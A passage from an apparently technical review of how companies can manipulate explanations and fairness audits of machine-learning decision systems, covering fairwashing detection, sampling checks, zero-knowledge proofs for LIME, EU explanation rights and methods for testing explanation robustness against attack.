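Customers could also pool the decisions and explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what such a group could learn. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around one person. To check the rule, the group needs to compare it with the decisions that other people in the same region received.

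These regions are often tiny. Suppose a region covers half the population on each of 20 independent features. Only about one person in a million falls inside it, so a million customers would include, on average, one who could test a given explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that smaller regions make the audit harder, and conclude that customers can't verify explanations this way in typical problems with many features. Their result covers gradient explanations and LIME but not SHAP, which has no clear region. It also assumes that the group can't choose its queries, whereas an auditor who can submit invented applicants could place them inside the region.

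Checking an explanation is easier when the company supplies one substitute model for everyone. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test called FRAUD-Detect, which compares the substitute's mistakes between groups. Suppose the real model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the substitute approves 50% of each. The substitute can agree with the real model 90% of the time for both groups, even though all its mistakes about men are refusals and all its mistakes about women are approvals. A substitute built honestly would be more likely to make similar mistakes about both groups.

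Even an honest imitation makes a model look somewhat fairer than it is. If it approves a share $T$ of the people the model approved and a share $F$ of those the model refused, and these shares are the same for both groups, then

$$\text{gap in the imitation} = (T - F) \times \text{gap in the model}.$$

With $T = 95\%$ and $F = 5\%$, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 18. The auditor must therefore tolerate some difference before suspecting fraud, and a company that knows the test can exploit this tolerance. In one case based on the Florida records, the model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2 on the test's scale, the company could present a substitute with no gap and pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 10.7 points. Even the stricter threshold let the company hide half the gap, although Shamsabadi and colleagues call the test robust to an informed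 adversary.

FRAUD-Detect needs the model's real decisions and each person's group. An auditor with that information can directly calculate the gap in the model's decisions between groups, so the test mainly adds evidence that the company's explanation was misleading. Checking the substitute model on new cases may not help much, because *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2021) found that these substitutes can also justify decisions about people they were not built to explain.

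### Audits that rely on fairness scores

Auditors can ignore the company's explanations and measure the gap between groups themselves, but the company can manipulate that measurement too. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much unfairness a company can add after passing an audit. Their result concerns fairness scores, not explanations.

In their model, the auditor records the system's decisions about at most $B$ people. The company can then deploy any other system that gives the same answers for those people. The gap can grow by at least

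$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group, and $N$ is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with half of each group approved. To favour men as much as possible, the company would approve the 500 refused men and refuse the 500 approved women, so $N = 1{,}000$. If the auditor checked 200 of these people, the gap could still rise from zero to 80 points.

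No real lender would do this, because its new decisions would have little to do with who repays. The bound assumes a company that can change any unchecked decision and doesn't care about accuracy. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary logistic regression or neural networks, the gap grew by less than the bound. Checking more people helped in both theory and experiments, but didn't remove the problem.

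### The case against explanations between opponents

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that when the two sides have opposing interests, the law should not rely on explanations computed after a decision. The paper accepts that such explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, for example when developers look for errors in their own model.

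People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, challenge it or do better next time, and all of these require the explanation to be true. But a complicated model has no single true explanation. Even for the very simple lender's formula at the start of this report, different methods identified different features as responsible. A company can therefore get a favourable explanation without falsifying anything, by choosing the method, its settings, the background data and even the model.

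Bordt and colleagues show how much these choices let a company vary its explanations. On diabetes data, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations of the same prediction could be quite different. In the German Credit dataset, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. If an honest bank could have given any of them, an auditor has little basis for objecting to the one a bank selected.

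*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that cherry-picking can be hard to detect, even for an auditor with full access to the procedure that generates the counterfactuals. On standard measures, such as how much an applicant would have to change, legitimate explanations often differed more from each other than cherry-picked ones differed from the rest.

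Bordt and colleagues argue that giving an examiner more access doesn't make a company's explanations useful. The examiner has to query the model even to check whether an explanation relates to it. An examiner who can do that should test the model's decisions for discrimination and ignore the explanations. Access to the source code would expose crude tampering, but the examiner would still have no standard for deciding which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

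Regulators could take away most of a company's choices by fixing the explanation method, settings and background data in advance. This would stop the company from picking whichever method gives the most favourable explanations. The company could still pick a model that looks favourable under the prescribed method, or train one to mislead it, so this approach works best alongside checks on the model.

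Explanations may be redundant for an examiner but not for an applicant, who gets one decision and can't run an audit. If a bank states that another 2,000 in savings would be enough for approval, the applicant can save the money and apply again. A second refusal would be evidence against the bank. This works only if the bank has to honour its statement for some time, because otherwise it can reply that the model has changed.

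The argument is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. An examiner who changes only an applicant's gender and checks whether the decision changes is computing a simple explanation. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can resemble explanation methods, and insist only that the examiner design and run them. Examiners may also need explanations. Popoola and Sheppard describe two applicants from different groups who both get a loan, although the model penalises one more heavily for debt, which a comparison of approval rates would miss. The argument therefore supports, at most, a conclusion about who should compute the explanation, and an independent examiner can still use LIME or SHAP.

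### Access, independent data and representative samples

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho varied three resources: access to a model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the neural network that did the auditing. For measuring a gap between groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to internals. But access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the layers closest to the input helped most.

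The audited models in both tasks were small classifiers trained for the study. The researchers trained the auditing network on examples of honest and manipulated answers, which a real auditor might not have. The study tested manipulated answers, not manipulated explanations, so it gives only indirect support for the view that an auditor needs internal access to catch a company that explains the wrong model.

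An auditor who can't see inside the model can compare the company's answers with information from elsewhere. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, under its assumptions about audits, that nobody can detect fairwashing from the company's answers alone. A trusted second source, even an imperfect one, makes detection possible. For example, an auditor might collect the decisions that real customers received and look for conflicts with what the company reported.

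The auditor can also hide queries with known answers among the others. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes this for fairness scores. The auditor gets the true answers in advance, for instance through the service that ordinary customers use, so a single altered answer to a hidden query exposes the company. If a company changes 5% of its answers at random, 50 hidden queries will catch it about 92% of the time. If it recognises half of the hidden queries and answers those honestly, the figure falls to about 72%.

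Companies often choose the records that an auditor sees. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that selects records to pass a common test of discrimination, under which the approval rate of one group must be at least 80% of the other's. The paper recommends that a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset check whether the sample is plausibly a random draw from it. The authority can draw many random samples of the same size, measure how far each one differs from the full data, and reject the company's sample if it differs more than nearly all of them do.

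Small samples make this check weak. Suppose a company really approves 30% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.6. It submits a sample of 100 women, 38 of them approved, and 100 men, 47 of them approved. The ratio in the sample is 0.81, which passes, and chance alone could easily produce both figures. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same percentages.

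A sample whose scores look representative can still distort explanations, as in the attack on SHAP by Laberge and colleagues, so the authority should also compare the other features.

### Proving that the company ran the right calculation

All these checks become easier if the company can't switch models. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent switching while keeping the model secret. The system is partly a response to Bordt and colleagues, whose conclusion the paper quotes at the start.

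The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. If the bank later uses different weights, they won't match the string. For each applicant, the bank then sends the prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This kind of proof lets the applicant check that the bank did a calculation correctly without learning anything else about the secret numbers in it.

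The proof has to cover each step of LIME:

- The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and together these determine the altered copies of the application. The bank therefore can't keep drawing copies until it likes the result.
- The bank proves that the committed model gave the stated answer for every copy.
- The bank proves that LIME's linear formula fits these answers almost as well as any formula could. It doesn't have to repeat the whole search inside the proof. It supplies a lower limit on the best possible error and shows that its own error is close to that limit.

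In the experiments, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the applicant needed at most 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof was about 13 kilobytes. A version of LIME that first searches for the nearest point with a different decision took 4.85 minutes to prove and 0.30 seconds to check.

These times are for very small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units and at most 23 input features. LIME used 300 altered copies per explanation, far fewer than usual. Even so, a bank with 10,000 applications a day would need about 250 hours of computing time daily on a 64-processor server like the one in the experiments. Larger models would take longer, although explicitly splitting the work between processors, which the researchers had not done, might reduce the time.

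The proof shows that the bank explained the model it committed to, which rules out the substitution that Le Merrer and Trédan showed no single applicant could detect. But the bank could commit to a model trained both to discriminate and to produce harmless-looking explanations, and every proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues point out that preventing this would require a further proof of how the bank trained the model, which other researchers are working on. The bank might also commit to LIME settings that favour it, so someone independent should choose them. Even then, the proof wouldn't make LIME more faithful or stable.

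### Rights to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2022 it was unclear how much explanation this required, and Bordt and colleagues, writing that year, expected the EU Court of Justice to settle the question. The Court settled much of it in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

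The Court held that the customer could demand from the company a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. An explanation of a substitute model would not meet this standard, because that model was not the one applied to her data, but the customer would have no way of knowing that she had received such an explanation.

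The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and a company could choose whichever it preferred from many valid counterfactuals. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. An independent body therefore sees the information, but the ruling doesn't require it to test the model.

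Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems have a right to ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers many systems used for credit, hiring and public benefits, but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds that Article 86 covers. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but the article depends on the rules it would delay to define which systems are high-risk. Anyone who wants to use the right should therefore check the Act's current text.

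Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation but no way to verify it. Other parts of the Act give market surveillance authorities access to the training and testing data of high-risk systems, and to the source code if other checks aren't enough. An authority could use this access to run its own tests on the model, which the person receiving the explanation can't do.

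## How to test whether explanations withstand attack

Most of the results so far depend on a score for how much an explanation changed. A badly chosen score can make a harmless change look like a successful attack, and a weak attack can make a poor defence look strong.

### When a measure exaggerates the change

Take a heat map on a grid of five rows and six columns, with the same scores in every row.

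| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The vertical stripe in the map has moved one cell to the right. Hardly anyone would notice a one-pixel shift in a photograph hundreds of pixels wide. But the five highest-scored cells were all in column 3 and are now all in column 4, so the top-5 overlap is zero. The rank correlation is 0.43.

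Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, propose counting near misses as matches. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-scored pixels before the attack, $T_k$ the highest-scored ones afterwards, and $N_w$ an operation that adds every pixel within $w$ rows and columns. They then measure

$$\frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}.$$

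The first measure is the share of original top pixels with a new top pixel nearby, and the second is the share of new top pixels with an original one nearby. With $w = 1$, both are 100% for the grid.

They applied these measures to integrated gradients, using random noise and the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. They set the tolerance $w$ to 1 for the two MNIST datasets, 2 for the flower photographs and 3 for ImageNet.

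| Images | Change to the input | Top-k overlap | Original pixels with a new one nearby | New pixels with an original one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Attack | 46% | 94% | 62% |
| | Noise | 74% | 98% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Attack | 38% | 94% | 91% |
| | Noise | 54% | 95% | 94% |
| Flowers | Attack | 18% | 51% | 41% |
| | Noise | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| ImageNet | Attack | 5% | 32% | 28% |
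| | Noise | 31% | 85% | 85% |

On ImageNet, top-k overlap clearly exaggerates the effect of noise, which moved most of the important pixels only slightly. But the attack moved about 70% of them further than the tolerance allows. Kamath and colleagues conclude that explanations appear fragile because the measures are fragile. Their results support this for Fashion-MNIST but not for the larger ImageNet photographs.

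A tolerance can also hide real changes. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so the 3-by-3 neighbourhoods of 100 randomly scattered top pixels would cover about 68% of the image. An unrelated heat map could therefore score about 68% on the first measure.

The problem is worse for the same paper's second proposal, which spreads out the top pixels by skipping the neighbours of those already chosen. This raises the scores for attacked ImageNet pictures to 73–75%, but 1,000 randomly scattered pixels with 7-by-7 neighbourhoods would cover about 61% of the picture. Testers who use such a measure should also report the score for the explanations of two unrelated pictures.

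Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare the original and altered maps of flower photographs. They report that people's answers agreed with the new measure rather than with top-k overlap 70% and 81% of the time for two attacked maps, and 94% of the time for a map altered by noise. They don't give the number of participants, but 27 answers would produce exactly the first two percentages.

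The survey also counted people as agreeing if they found the maps dissimilar but thought both explained the picture, or if they preferred the attacked map. In one example, more than half of the people counted as agreeing preferred the attacked map, which is an outcome an attacker would want.

Researchers still use top-k overlap. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports it for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, which at least shows whether a result depends on $k$. It is also useful to compare an attack's effect with the normal disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that tested six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. An attack that lowers the correlation to 0.5 therefore changes the explanation no more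 than switching methods often would.

### When the changed explanation is correct

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. An attack may change how the model reaches its prediction, and a good explanation should then change too. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, since a two-class model that guessed at random would keep its label half the time.

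To show that this can happen, they built a text classifier in two parts. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the second receives only those words, so the selection shows which information the model used without any explanation method. They then replaced words with synonyms, looking for versions that kept the label but changed the selection. With up to 10% of the words replaced, they found a version that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the film-review sentences. With up to 20% replaced, they found one for 50.5%.

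This shows that a model's reasoning can change while its label stays the same. It doesn't show how often such changes explain the attacks on heat maps, because the classifier was unusual and selected only a few words from each sentence.

A simple inequality helps to separate the two faults. Let $A$ be the distance between the explanations of two inputs, and $B$ the distance between the model's actual behaviour at those inputs, measured on the same scale. If each explanation is wrong by at most $e$, then $A$ and $B$ can differ by at most $2e$, so

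$$e \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,|A - B|.$$

If LIME gives two different explanations of the same input because of its random sampling, at least one must be wrong, since the model hasn't changed and $B$ is zero. But when the gradient of the function that returns the larger of two numbers flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the function's local behaviour flips too, so $A$ equals $B$ and the change is no evidence against the gradient. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves a related result, that if explanations are much more sensitive than the model, their worst-case error can't fall below a certain level.

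The inequality also covers explanation-preserving attacks. If the model's behaviour changes and the heat map doesn't, $A$ is zero and $B$ is large, so the map is wrong for at least one of the inputs.

Researchers disagree about whether stability is a sign of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation accurately describes the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones, while *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats stability and faithfulness as aims that a method has to balance. Stability and faithfulness are compatible when the model itself behaves steadily, but they conflict when it doesn't.

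Measuring $B$ is the hard part. Testers usually change the features that an explanation marks as important and see how much the model's output changes, but the result depends on how they change those features. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods for text in this way. One did best when they deleted words, another when they replaced words with likely alternatives, and the third when they covered words with a blank token. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) presents an explanation deliberately designed to exploit such tests, and it scored better on them than Grad-CAM.

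Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to avoid attributing the model's instability to the explanation method. They compare the explanations of two inputs only if the inputs are close together and their scores for the predicted class differ by at most a threshold $\delta$. For each image, they train a generator to produce such neighbours, then average the distances between the explanations.

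This is stricter than requiring the same label, but equal scores don't guarantee equal behaviour. In the larger-number example, both inputs have the same score, yet their gradients are completely different and both gradients are correct. Kiourti and colleagues also chose a large $\delta$ in their experiments, so in practice the main limit on the score was that the label had to stay the same.

Even a correct explanation can mislead. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient gives the second number no importance, which is true for increases of less than 0.01. But raising the second number by 0.5 raises the output by 0.49, so an accurate gradient would mislead someone deciding which number to raise by 0.5. Likewise, learning that a heat map correctly described an unstable model doesn't help a radiologist who used it and took a biopsy from the wrong place. Whether the problem is in the model or the explanation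 method matters more to the developer, who has to decide which one to retrain or replace.

### Average and worst cases

A tester can add random noise to an input and average the resulting changes in the explanation. This suits accidental disturbances, such as noise in a scanner, but is little help in judging whether the explanation would withstand an attacker. For that, the tester needs to search for the most damaging change of a given size.

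The difference between the effects of an attack and random noise grows with the number of inputs. In the earlier example of a single unit with $d$ inputs, an attacker who moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the most damaging direction changes the signal entering the unit by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the signal typically changes by only about $\epsilon$. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

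Averaging over images also hides failures. If an attack leaves 95 heat maps untouched and completely replaces five, the average overlap is still 95%. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that changing a method's settings, or even its random seed, could give a different explanation, and that average accuracy scores over a dataset did not reflect this. A test report should therefore give the share of inputs whose explanations changed by more than a stated amount.

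A search for attacks can only show that the worst possible change to an explanation is at least as bad as the worst one it found. A proof can set an upper limit on that change, and Wang and Kong (2023) derive one in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations*. If the worst change found is far below the upper limit, the tester doesn't know how robust the explanation is.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

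Researchers need to test a defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Both the Karlsruhe backdoors and ADV² did much better once their designers took the defence into account. Noppel and Wressnegger expect many existing filters for altered inputs to work against attacks on explanations too, except filters that rely on explanations. They knew of no one who had evaluated an input-cleaning method specifically against these attacks.

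An attack can also fail because its search has no gradient to follow, as happens in ReLU networks, where the second derivatives are zero. A naive search would make the explanation at (1.00, 0.99) look perfectly stable, although moving each number by 0.01 reverses it.

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed an evaluation framework that doesn't need the usual remedy of replacing ReLU with softplus during the search. It explains the logarithm of the predicted class's probability instead of its raw score. Within one region of a ReLU network, the raw scores are $Wx + c$ for some fixed $W$ and $c$. If $p$ is the list of class probabilities and $e_i$ is a list with 1 for class $i$ and 0 elsewhere, then

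$$\nabla \log p_i = W^\top(e_i - p), \qquad \nabla^2 \log p_i = -W^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W.$$

The second derivative is no longer zero, because the probabilities change even where the raw scores are linear. The framework then searches for the change $\delta$ that maximises

$$\left\|\frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|} - \frac{h(x+\delta)}{\|h(x+\delta)\|}\right\| - \gamma\,\|\ell(x) - \ell(x+\delta)\|,$$

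where $h$ is the explanation, $\ell$ is the list of log-probabilities and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for changing the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues run the same search on every defence, and report accuracy, training time and the number of settings to tune alongside the result. This exposed the smoothed network that had perfectly stable explanations but was only guessing.

The search also has little to guide it when a model is almost certain of its answer, because $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is then close to zero. With only two classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", the gradient within a region changes in length but not in direction. The framework compares only directions, so the search gets no guidance there. The experiments used datasets with ten classes, so they did not test this case. A careful tester would therefore also run the softplus version and report whichever attack did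 more damage.

The framework also has the same problem with small shifts. The stripe that moved by one cell would score 0.79, which is worse than the ordinary ResNet50's score of 0.61.

Changing the measure an attack targets doesn't automatically produce an adaptive attack. When Kamath and colleagues redesigned the top-k attack to target their new measure, it became weaker even by that measure. Such attacks may be hard to design, or this search may just have been a poor one.

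### A test in six steps

1. State what the attacker can access and wants to achieve. A defence against someone who alters images may do nothing against someone who trains the model. If the goal is a particular false explanation, Noppel and Wressnegger suggest using the real explanation of another input. A made-up target, such as zero importance for every feature, may be impossible to reach, and failing to reach it would prove nothing about the defence.

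2. Keep accuracy fixed. Compare the defended and undefended models at about the same accuracy, and check that the attack leaves the label as it was if that is part of the goal. A penalty like the one in the framework discourages a change of label but doesn't rule it out.

3. Test several explanation methods. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), one version of the proposed defence raised the top-8 overlap under attack on census data from 87.6% to 92.1% for the input gradient and from 94.0% to 99.3% for SmoothGrad. For integrated gradients, the overlap fell from 71.8% to 54.0%. The tester should also record each method's settings and reference input, since these help to determine what the explanation means.

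4. Attack the defence itself. Give the attacker full knowledge of it, try several kinds of search, and continue until more steps stop helping. The same attack should first succeed on an undefended model, because otherwise its failure may only show that the attack doesn't work.

5. Report the cost. This includes training time, the time needed for each explanation, and any loss of accuracy or faithfulness on unaltered inputs.

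6. Check with human readers. Ask them to make the decision that the explanation is meant to support, and include pairs of identical maps to find out how often people report differences that aren't there. Asking which map looks right is a poor substitute. When Ju and colleagues deleted the questions from a reading test, their model kept the same answer 64% of the time, so a faithful explanation of this model could look absurd to a person.

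To avoid mistaking a change in the model for a fault in the explanation, Ju and colleagues also suggest using a model that already resists ordinary attacks and leaving out predictions made with low confidence. A confidence cutoff would not have excluded Ghorbani and colleagues' sunflower example, in which the model became more confident while the explanation changed. It would also exclude the uncertain cases in which people may need explanations most.

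### How far the evidence reaches

Much of the evidence about robustness comes from a few image datasets. The flower dataset has only 136 test pictures, and the MNIST digits are 28 pixels wide. Mehrpanah and colleagues used three small image datasets and left larger ones to future work. Researchers have also run tests on text and tables, but a tolerance for neighbouring pixels has no obvious equivalent for the columns of a loan application.

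A second team has checked some findings. Kamath and colleagues ran the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues on the same network, using images that team had provided, and top-k overlap again fell sharply. Results on defences are harder to reconcile. Using their own framework, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that adversarial training made a ResNet50's gradients more stable. But when Kamath and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet images, top-k overlap was 38% for an ordinary ResNet50 and only 17% for an adversarially trained one. Allowing a tolerance of three pixels narrowed the gap, to 79% and 72%. The two teams used different images, disturbances and measures, and only a replication that changed one of these at a time could show which mattered.

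The published attacks are also demonstrations by researchers. The roughly 30 works in Noppel and Wressnegger's table of attacks are all research papers. Researchers also carried out the few experiments elsewhere that came closer to real use, including the attack on a vendor's radiology prototype and the reconstruction of personal data through explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Such papers show what an attacker could do, but not whether anyone has done it for gain.

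Real attacks would be hard to recognise, because a hospital has no untouched heat map to compare with a false one, and a single applicant can't detect a substitute model. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that no attack took place.
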